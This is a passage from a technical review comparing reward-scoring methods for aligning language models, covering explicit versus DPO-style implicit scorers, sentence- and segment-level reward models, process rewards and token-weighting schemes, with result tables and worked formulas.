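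In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They trained one set of scorers on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to math problems. For the chat data, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning. The other tests came from the math and code parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

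| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

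The researchers tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ only on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the results were similar.

The explicit scorer is more accurate on reworded chat responses, but rewording narrows its lead from 10.6 points to 6.3. Its accuracy falls by 8.7 points, while the implicit scorer's falls by only 4.4. Razin and colleagues explain the large gap on the unaltered test pairs by arguing that new responses are a kind of rewording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens. That is plausible, but the translations fit the theory less well. If shared tokens were all that mattered, the implicit scorer should fall furthest behind in another language, yet the gap is 10.8 points for English paraphrases, 5.0 for Spanish translations and 2.9 for French ones.

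The RewardMATH results support the theory more strongly. Both scorers are almost perfect on new pairs from that dataset, but on the mathematics pairs from RewardBench the implicit scorer's accuracy falls to about chance while the explicit scorer stays almost perfect. Razin and colleagues class this test as a change of tokens, since the subject is still mathematics. However, the RewardBench pairs come from a separate collection and aren't rewordings of the RewardMATH solutions, so other differences between the two collections may contribute to the drop.

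On unfamiliar subjects, the advantage often shifts to the implicit scorer. After training on chat, it leads by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics (0.737 against 0.513) and by 8 on code, and the two scorers are level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it leads by 14 points on code, but both scorers are slightly worse than chance on every version of the chat data. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for the implicit scorer's lead to future work. The token-level theory doesn't predict this lead, but it also gives no reason to expect the explicit scorer to win.

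These findings also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on held-out pairs and a lead for the explicit reward model on almost every other test. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since Lin and colleagues' other datasets contain dialogues, answers to questions and summaries, which are closer to ordinary chat than mathematics and code are. The amount of training data may matter too. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs for five passes, until both scorers ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. With so few pairs, a scorer that learns mainly about particular tokens is trained on fewer of them, so the ten-point gap on held-out chat responses may shrink with more data.

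### Intermediate positions are not the problem

An explicit scorer reads only the final state, while an implicit one uses a state at every position. Halfway through an answer, the network can't know how it will end, so it would be natural to blame the gap on these intermediate states. Razin and colleagues tested this with a modified explicit scorer. They took the internal state after each token of the response, averaged all these states into one vector, and applied a single learned vector $u$ to the average:

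$$r(x,y)=\Big\langle u,\;\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}h_{x,y_{\le k}}\Big\rangle=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big\langle u,h_{x,y_{\le k}}\big\rangle$$

Much like the ordinary explicit scorer, the modified scorer was more accurate than the implicit scorers when text was reworded or translated, but not on mathematics and code.

A dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so the right-hand side of the formula shows that the modified scorer gives every position its own number and averages the numbers, just as a length-averaged DPO loss does with log-ratios. It still generalises like an explicit reward model, so neither using intermediate positions nor averaging one number per token is enough to cause the gap. The remaining difference is where the numbers come from. An explicit scorer uses the same vector $u$ for every token, so what it learns from one wording also applies to another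 that produces similar states. In an implicit scorer, each number depends on the output matrix's row for that particular token.

The researchers also removed the reference model from the implicit scorer, so that the score was the log-probability of the response. The gap remained, so subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities doesn't explain it either.

This is the most informative experiment on the cause of the gap, but it used only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and one training set. It tested an average of the states, not a sum, so it doesn't show what happens when the score can grow with length. The average also includes the final state, although in a response of 200 tokens that state has only 1/200 of the weight. Razin and colleagues note that intermediate states might still do harm where the last token can reverse the meaning of everything before it.

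### Changing what the probabilities measure

If the trouble comes from the way token probabilities respond to training, one could keep the implicit scorer and alter that step. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes removing the log-softmax. A network first gives each token in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and the log-softmax turns the logits $z$ into log-probabilities:

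$$\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=z_{y_t}-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Without the second term, each token's contribution depends on its own logit, and raising one token no longer lowers the others. The paper argues that DPO needs a larger model to fit its objective, and that learning is inefficient because the vocabulary is huge and most of its tokens are rare. It reports that the change makes the implicit scorer more effective, and suggests using it in PRIME, a reinforcement learning method based on implicit rewards.

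The change can't fix the failure in the one-token theorem. When both responses to a prompt are one token long, the second term is the same for each, so it cancels from the margin and leaves the loss unchanged. In the example above, "certainly" and "never" would each change by 0 instead of −0.20, and the scorer still couldn't distinguish them. In longer responses, the terms stop cancelling after the first token where the two texts differ, so the change can make a difference. However, a sum of logits isn't the log-probability of a response, so the derivation showing that a DPO model is optimal for the reward it represents no longer applies.

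A model can also score a response using the probability of a token that isn't part of it. Razin and colleagues tested scorers that append a question asking whether the response is correct and take the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, these scorers had an accuracy of 0.714 on new pairs, 0.666 on reworded ones and 0.616 on mathematics and code, close to the ordinary explicit scorers in the last two tests. After training on RewardMATH, they reached 0.918 on RewardBench mathematics, where the implicit scorers had 0.515. They also ranked all the reworded agree-or-disagree answers correctly. Their training loss differs from the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that a token probability can be a good score as long as the same token is used to score every response.

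### A verdict read from the last token

LaSeR, the method of Yang and colleagues, builds such a verdict into the model that writes the answers. To avoid the length bias of the summed log-ratio, they apply the form of DPO's reward to a single token, $z$, that the model might produce after its solution.

The derivation follows that of DPO. Suppose the model must judge a finished solution $y$ by writing one token, where $z$ means "correct", and receives a reward of 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. With the usual KL penalty, here with coefficient $\beta_v$, the reward for writing $z$ satisfies

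$$\hat r(x,y,z)=\beta_v\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)}+\beta_v\log Z(x,y)$$

Unlike the constant in DPO, this one depends on the solution, so it doesn't cancel when one compares two solutions. Yang and colleagues make its effect negligible by setting $z$ to a special token that the model never uses in its answers. In their Qwen models, the reference probability of this token is about $e^{-23}$. With $\beta_v=0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies that probability by $e^{10}$, which raises the constant from 1 to only about 1.000002. If the token's reference probability were instead $e^{-9}$, their upper limit for common words, the constant could be about 3.7.

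The reference log-probability hardly varies between solutions, so they replace it with its average and no longer need to run the reference model. The score becomes

$$r_s(x,y)=0.1\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)+23\big)$$

During reinforcement learning, an extra squared-error loss pulls this score towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. A score of 1 means the special token has a probability of $e^{-13}$, about two in a million, and a score of 0 means about one in ten billion. These probabilities are so low that the token barely interferes with the model's writing. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to predict a verdict with a probability near 1, it got worse at mathematical reasoning.

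LaSeR is closer to an explicit reward model than to DPO, although it uses a log-ratio. The log-probability of $z$ is the dot product of the final internal state with the output matrix's row for $z$, minus the softmax constant. That row serves as $u$, and the score is computed from the finished response without summing over its tokens.

Yang and colleagues measure how well the score separates correct from incorrect solutions by taking the harmonic mean of its percentage accuracy on each group. They compared the score with separate reward models for mathematics on up to five benchmarks.

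| Model that wrote the solutions | LaSeR's own score | Better of two separate 7B scorers | Separate 72B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 72.5 | 71.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 77.6 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 39 to 51 when given a second prompt to judge their own solutions. With LaSeR, a model can come close to a scorer ten times its size using one extra token per solution. The comparison partly favours LaSeR, because each model had been trained to judge its own solutions and the separate scorers had not been trained on them. LaSeR also needs a way to check answers during training, which is available for mathematics but not for most conversation. On general reasoning questions, where another model checked the answers, the figure was only 65 to 70, and using the score as an additional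 training reward made the model worse.

### What a separate scorer costs

Scoring the whole response with a separate model usually brings back training steps that DPO avoids. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a trade-off in which RLHF generalises better but needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. Training also has to turn the score for the whole response into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, and a single score doesn't show which tokens to make more likely. PPO therefore adds a value model, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come.

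Using the reward model only to label data takes less compute. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several responses to each new prompt, a scorer picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the pair. Lin and colleagues used this method with Gemma 2B to compare the two kinds of scorer, both trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

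| Scorer that labels the new pairs | Starting model | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Labels from the explicit scorer added 3.8 points to the DPO model, compared with 1.0 for labels from the implicit one. Both cases used DPO's loss, which sums token log-probabilities, so training with that sum could still benefit from better whole-response judgements from a separate model. The result comes from one small model, and the method requires training a second one, but it avoids reinforcement learning.

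A separate scorer also makes its own mistakes, which training can exploit. As Lin and colleagues explain, a reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences, but the language model keeps changing and soon writes responses unlike any in that set. If the reward model scores some of these too highly, further training produces more of them, and the learned reward rises while the quality falls. Grinsztajn and colleagues saw an example near the end of their summarisation runs, when the model produced endless punctuation.

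Razin and colleagues found that such a scorer can be misleading outside the subject it was trained on. They also measured the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair, relative to the overall spread of scores. Explicit scorers gave larger gaps than implicit ones on average in every category of test, which helps reinforcement learning because it learns little from nearly equal scores. But the explicit scorers trained on chat had a gap of 1.09 on RewardBench mathematics, slightly more than the 1.01 on chat itself, even though they scored the wrong solution higher almost half the time (accuracy was 0.513). Reinforcement learning on such scores would change the model substantially in ways that have almost nothing to do with correctness.

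DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues wondered in 2023 whether a slight decline late in one of their runs was due to over-optimisation, and Park and colleagues later found that the implicit scores of a model's own answers rise with length. With an explicit reward model, developers can at least test the scorer before they use it to train a language model, and replace it if it fails.

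## The case for scoring each sentence of a response

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model gets only one score for a response of hundreds of tokens. Scoring every token gives denser feedback, but a token often means little by itself. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Brit", "cod" and "neo" as examples from the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. The contribution of such a fragment depends on the tokens that follow it.

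Several groups have therefore chosen to score sentences, which fall between tokens and whole responses. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues compare this to marking an essay, where a reader judges one piece at a time and then forms an overall view. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that preference labels are unreliable and apply only to whole responses, so dividing them very finely can amplify their errors. People tend to judge things like whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and each of these judgements applies to roughly a sentence of text.

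### From running scores to a response score

Qiu and colleagues first split each response with SaT, a neural network trained to find sentence boundaries, and insert a special marker after each sentence. A scoring layer then reads the network's internal state at each marker. That state depends on all the text so far, so the output $R_i$ is a running score for the response up to the end of sentence $i$. The score of the sentence itself is the change in the running score:

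$$s_i=R_i-R_{i-1}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score of the prompt alone. The response score is a weighted sum of the sentence scores, with weights from an attention mechanism:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

One added layer computes the vector $q$ from the state at the end of the complete response, and another computes $k_i$ from the state at the end of sentence $i$. A sentence is meant to get more weight if the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the two response scores in each pair. Individual sentences have no labels, so training can produce any sentence scores and weights that reproduce the preferences between whole responses.

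Suppose a response has three sentences and the running score starts at 0.

| Sentence | Running score | Sentence score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Total | | 0.7 | | 0.11 |

The unweighted sentence scores add up to 0.7, the last running score, because the intermediate scores cancel, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If all sentences have the same weight, their model becomes a response-level scorer, so any difference between the two must come from the weights.

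The weights can change which response wins. Suppose the other response has running scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It loses on the unweighted total, 0.5 to 0.7, but with the same weights it wins by 0.18 to 0.11. The weights also have an odd side effect, which appears when one rewrites the first response's total in terms of its running scores:

$$0.5\times0.7-0.2\times1.0-0.1\times0.4=0.11$$

When later sentences have larger weights, a high running score early in the response lowers the total. Training can adjust the running scores to compensate, but then they are no longer simple forecasts of the response score.

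In reinforcement learning, the individual sentence scores matter as well as their total. Each token receives the weighted scores of its own sentence and all later ones, minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, tokens in the first sentence receive 0.11, those in the second 0.03 and those in the third −0.15. A response-level scorer would give all of them 0.7, including those in the third sentence, which made the response worse.

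### What the comparisons found

Qiu and colleagues trained their scorers from Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. On the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, the sentence-level scorer was 2.7 points more accurate on average than a response-level one, and its lead was largest in the reasoning category, at more than 4 points. They then used each scorer to train Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the two resulting models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the model trained with sentence scores won.

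| Opponent | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with a response-level scorer | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Trained with a token-level scorer | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Trained with the sentence-level scorer's total only | 55.8 | 53.4 |

Against the response-level scorer, most of the advantage disappears after correcting for length, leaving a win rate of 51.4%. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, the standard error with 805 prompts is about 1.8 points, so this result is hard to tell from a tie. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, also favoured the sentence-level scorer. The scorer did better at choosing among finished answers. When it picked the best of 32 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the win rate over the model's default answers was more than 5 points higher than with the other scorers.

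The ablations leave some doubt about the attention weights. Qiu and colleagues trained versions without the special marker and compared each with the response-level scorer. The full method won 54.9% of comparisons, or 52.2% with the length correction. A plain average of the running scores won 57.6%, or 49.8% with the correction. Qiu and colleagues describe the full method as the best overall on both measures, but the plain average has the higher raw win rate.

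Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different set-up. Their main method starts a new segment wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, because they expect tokens within a phrase to be easier to predict than the first token of a new phrase. A reward model scores each segment, and the response's score is the average of its segment scores. They trained Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, with PPO and tried four units of scoring.

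| Unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

Scoring each sentence produced the longest answers and a lower length-controlled win rate than giving the whole response a single score. These "sentences" also end at commas, colons and semicolons, so many are really clauses. Segments did best on every benchmark, but this depended heavily on how their rewards were adjusted during training. The reward model learns from the average of the segment rewards, while PPO maximises their sum, so the number of segments can affect the result. Yin and colleagues adjust each segment's reward by the mean and spread expected at its position in the response.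 Without any such adjustment, the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.05 to 19.64, a larger difference than between any two units in the table.

### Running scores need training of their own

Both groups tried to get sentence scores from a response-level reward model by scoring unfinished text and taking the change in score after each sentence, but this failed. The model of Qiu and colleagues won 76.5% of comparisons against one trained on sentence scores obtained this way. When Yin and colleagues used a response-level reward model to score segments, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, down from 18.9% before PPO.

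Ordinary training uses only the score at the last token, so nothing makes the earlier scores meaningful. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls each earlier score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the next score, so that it predicts how good the full response will be. The table shows how often, in percent, three kinds of scorer identified the preferred response from the complete text and from its first half.

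| Starting model | Ordinary reward model, complete / half | DPO-style scorer, complete / half | Nikulkov's scorer, complete / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

Halfway through a response, the ordinary reward model is often no more accurate than chance. The DPO-style scorer is much more accurate at that point without any extra terms, although it is 6 to 11 points less accurate on complete responses. A summed log-ratio therefore contains usable information about parts of a response, even when it is less accurate on the whole response.

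### Step scores from partial sums

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use this property to score the steps of mathematical solutions. A scorer that rates each step is called a process reward model, and training one usually requires a label for every step. One way to get such labels automatically is to have a model complete the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight completions per step, that takes 80 completions per problem. Yuan and colleagues instead train a scorer on labels for whole solutions, using DPO's log-ratio as the score, and then add up the log-ratios only as far as step $t$:

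$$q_t=\beta\sum_{i\le t}\ell_i=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\;\big|\;x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The score of a step is $q_t-q_{t-1}$, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. This holds because $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the trained model's probability for a complete response divided by the reference model's. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's completions cancels the reference probabilities of those completions, leaving the ratio for the text so far multiplied by the total probability of all completions under the trained model, which is 1.

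This extends the result of Rafailov and colleagues on DPO to any loss that uses the same score, including losses that don't need pairs. But the identity holds for every trained model, even one that has learned nothing useful. It guarantees that the partial sums predict the score the model will give the finished solution, and that score may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. They then used it to choose the best of 64 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. It did better than their version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling completions. Collecting labels that way takes about 39 times as much computation as training on whole solutions. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve results further.

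Yuan and colleagues ranked the 64 solutions by the lowest step score in each. Adding up the step scores would have given DPO's ordinary response score, because the terms cancel as they do in the three-sentence example. Taking the minimum suits mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, but it would be harsh on a chat response with one dull sentence.

### Margins between individual sentences

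Qiu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues derive scores for parts of a response from labels on the whole. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, buy the labels instead. GPT-4o rated every sentence in a preference dataset for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. The loss takes the highest-rated sentences of the preferred response and the lowest-rated sentences of the rejected one, and pairs them up. If the shorter response has $N$ sentences, there are $N$ pairs, each with its own margin:

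$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,a_k\sum_{t\in k}\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\,b_k\sum_{t\in k}\ell_t(y_l)\Big)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the combined ratings of the two sentences in pair $k$. Separate margins prevent one strong sentence from offsetting a weak one. If two pairs have margins of 2 and −1, their sum is 1, and the loss on that sum is 0.31. The separate losses are 0.13 and 1.31, so training concentrates on the second pair.

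The gains over DPO were small. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.1% with DPO to 31.5% for Qwen2 7B Instruct, and from 31.7% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Qwen2 had scored 30.7% before any preference training. On Arena-Hard, the gains were about 1 point, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2 points either way. Using only the helpfulness rating gave nearly the same results, so most of the improvement came from scoring sentences rather than from rating several aspects.

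### Sentence credit in 2026

Chen and colleagues keep an ordinary reward model and divide its score among the sentences. They set each sentence's share by replacing the sentence with alternatives and measuring how the reward changes. They then divide each share among the sentence's tokens. All shares are positive fractions of the total, so a sentence that damages a good response still receives positive credit. With a total of 0.7, the third sentence in the example above could not receive −0.3.

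Gemma 2 9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogues with the full method, with sentence shares only (spread evenly within each sentence), and with token weights only. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%. With a reward model as the judge, the full method still beat both, but the sentence-only version came closer, losing by 49.5% to 44.6%, while the token-only version lost by 52.2% to 43.5%. Stability is a better argument for scoring sentences. Early in training, the sentence-only version reached higher rewards than the token-only version while staying closer to the reference model. It was also more stable at high learning rates.

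*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) deals with a task in which sentences are easier to judge, namely writing long answers based on retrieved documents. A sentence earns no credit if it is copied, empty of content or unsupported by the documents. The usual method, GRPO, writes several answers to a prompt and gives every token in an answer the same signal, which depends on how that answer compares with the others. The new method compares sentences across the whole group:

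$$a_s=\frac{r_s-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_s$ is the credit of sentence $s$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all sentence credits in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose one answer has sentences with credits of 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1. If an answer's score is its average credit, GRPO gives +1 to every sentence in the first answer, including the unsupported one, and −1 to every sentence in the second, including the supported one. Comparing each sentence with all the sentences in the group gives +1 to the three supported sentences and −1 to the three unsupported ones.

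### Faults that belong to no single sentence

Every sentence in an answer can be true and useful while the answer as a whole is confusingly ordered or leaves out something the reader needed. To evaluate responses, Li and colleagues averaged the sentence ratings for helpfulness, correctness and safety, but used only the last sentence's rating for completeness and clarity, because these depend on everything before it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also starts from the observation that judging whether a response is useful often requires its context.

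This objection is weaker against running scores, which depend on all the earlier text. If the fifth sentence contradicts the second, the running score can fall at the fifth, but the penalty may then go to the wrong sentence. Suppose an answer about a drug first says that alcohol is safe with it and later advises the reader to avoid alcohol. Unless the scorer immediately recognised the first claim as false, the score drops at the later sentence, which is the correct one. With an omission, such as a missing warning for people with liver disease, no sentence contains the error. The running score can fall only as the answer ends, and in the model of Qiu and colleagues the last sentence's weight limits how much that fall counts.

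Code and mathematics are also harder to split into sentences. A full stop may belong to a decimal number or a function call, so Qiu and colleagues use a trained segmenter instead of punctuation rules. The smallest version of the segmenter gave the worst results, and the largest was hardly better than the medium one they chose. The difficulty of splitting doesn't seem to ruin the scores, since their largest gain on RewardBench was in reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. But even a correct boundary doesn't make a line of code a meaningful unit, because one missing bracket can break a function whose other lines are all fine.

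### Checking the sentence scores

The least settled question is whether the individual sentence scores are right, because preference labels test only the totals. Qiu and colleagues show an answer in which two practical suggestions score well and a complaint about school scores badly, and Yin and colleagues show that repeated sentences receive low scores. These examples are encouraging, but a few examples can easily mislead. Qiu and colleagues also print answers to a question about odd Christmas traditions. The model trained with token scores and the model trained with sentence scores both claim, in the same words, that English adults fill their own stockings. Qiu and colleagues mark the claim as false in the first model's answer but call the second model's answer accurate.

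Mathematics allows a proper test, because people can say which step is wrong. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 83,456 step labels for this purpose. Nikulkov used another benchmark, ProcessBench, in which a scorer must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The final score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, step scores from DPO-style partial sums reached 43.2 and Nikulkov's running scores reached 44.9. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels reached 78.3, though it is unknown how much of that gap is due to model size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark, after a scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did very poorly.

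Step labels don't remove every difficulty. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), even a strong scorer trained on step labels tended to flag errors later than they occurred. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses labels that mark only the first wrong step, because it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. In summaries and conversation, this is unclear even for the first sentence. Yin and colleagues note that people have no clear standard for judging a single segment of such text, although they can compare two complete responses fairly easily.

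## The case for giving tokens unequal weight

Preference labels don't show which sentence made a response better, let alone which token. Several methods nevertheless keep DPO's sum over tokens and change only the coefficients:

$$\hat r_w(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\ell_t(y)$$

DPO gives every token a weight $w_t$ of 1. Critics object that relatively few tokens decide whether a response is good, so the others mostly add noise. In the Canberra example, suppose the city names keep a weight of 1 and all other tokens get 0.1. The correct answer then scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, and the wrong one scores −0.3 + 0.1 × 1.8 = −0.12. The margin rises from −0.3 to 1.05, and the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.30.

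Whoever chose these weights already knew which tokens mattered, but a practical method has to estimate which ones matter, usually from only the whole-response labels and the models.

### Weights from estimated token rewards

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign a reward to each token in 1,000 instruction-following examples. In the preferred responses, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the reward, so the reward was clearly concentrated but still spread over many tokens.

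Their method, SePO, first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data. Each token's score is its log-ratio between the oracle and the oracle's reference model. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in the preferred response ($K_w$) and the lowest-scoring 30% in the rejected one ($K_l$), and gives all others a weight of zero. The main model then trains on average log-probabilities, without a reference model:

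$$m=\frac{c}{|K_w|}\sum_{t\in K_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\frac{c}{|K_l|}\sum_{t\in K_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

Here $c$ is a scaling constant. Yang and colleagues report that SePO beat competing methods on three benchmarks, and that an oracle could select tokens for a model up to 16.8 times its size.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use graded weights instead. (Despite the similar names, these two groups are not the ones behind LaSeR and LD-DPO.) They compare a model $\pi^+$ that favours good tokens with a model $\pi^-$ that favours bad ones:

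$$w_t=k\,e^{\mu c_t},\qquad c_t=\min\{U,\;\max\{L,\;\log p^+_t-\log p^-_t\}\}$$

Here $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and $c_t$ is their log-ratio, clamped between $L$ and $U$. The constant $\mu$ is positive for preferred responses and negative for rejected ones, so the most weight goes to the best parts of the preferred response and the worst parts of the rejected one. In the most successful version, $\pi^+$ is trained with ordinary DPO and $\pi^-$ with DPO on swapped labels. With $k=1$, $\mu=\pm1$, $L=-0.5$ and $U=1.5$, the weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

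Liu and colleagues justify unequal weights with an importance-sampling argument. They define an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward in every context, then reweight the real data to approximate it. To argue that variation in reward between tokens is harmful, they prove an upper bound on the probability that a preferred response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. The bound loosens as the possible range of token rewards widens, but a looser upper bound doesn't show that such mistakes become more common. This part of the argument is therefore weaker than they suggest.

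### Weights from attention and distance

Huang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, weight each token by the attention it receives when the starting model judges the pair. They read the attention from the last layer at the point where the model answers "A" or "B", and average it over the layer's attention heads and over both orders of presentation. With weights $a_t$ that add up to one in each response, the score is

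$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\ell_t(y)$$

In the training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the heaviest token in a response has a weight of about 0.09 on average, roughly 30 times the mean weight. "Yes", "No", "False" and the first part of "doesn't" are among the most heavily weighted tokens.

Huang and colleagues also trained each of two models using attention weights from the other. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

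| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | Own attention | Borrowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on chat | AlpacaEval | 22.88 | 21.55 | 26.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on chat | Arena-Hard | 38.54 | 49.72 | 58.21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 49.02 | 60.77 | 48.54 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 53.98 | 52.06 | 45.71 |

When the token weights come from its own attention, each model scores more than 11 points above DPO on one benchmark and 1 to 2 points below it on the other. The DPO models came from Meng and colleagues, who had tuned them separately, so the comparison also includes other differences in training. No run used equal or random weights under the new settings, and the closest substitute is training with weights borrowed from another model. On the Instruct model, using the weaker model's attention removes the whole gain on AlpacaEval, which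 suggests that the choice of weights matters and that the new settings alone don't explain the result.

Huang and colleagues also tested OTPO, a 2025 method based on optimal transport. In general, optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two collections, by choosing non-negative amounts $\Gamma_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

subject to constraints on how much each item must contribute. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between item $i$ in one collection and item $j$ in the other. OTPO derives its token weights from the Euclidean distances between the tokens' internal states. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.24% for the first model in the table and 51.26% for the second, 1.4 and 2.2 points above DPO. On Arena-Hard it gained nearly 8 points with the first model and lost more than 1 with the second.

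### Ignoring the most common tokens

A much simpler rule ignores content altogether. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, count how often each token type occurs in 4,000 training pairs and remove the commonest types from the score:

$$w(v)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } f(v)\le0.002\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(v)$ is the share of response tokens that are of type $v$. For Llama 3 this removes about 50 types, such as commas, full stops, "the" and "is", which make up 36% of the text in unseen responses. These tokens stay in the model's context.

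To test whether common tokens matter to people, the researchers edited responses from Anthropic's dialogues and scored them with PairRM, an existing reward model. PairRM's scores matched the human label on 67.8% of complete pairs. Deleting the common tokens lowered agreement to 61.4%, while deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered it to 56.7%. Keeping only the common tokens lowered it to 51.7%. All the edited texts are garbled, which makes the scores hard to interpret, but deleting the common tokens clearly lowered agreement less than deleting random ones.

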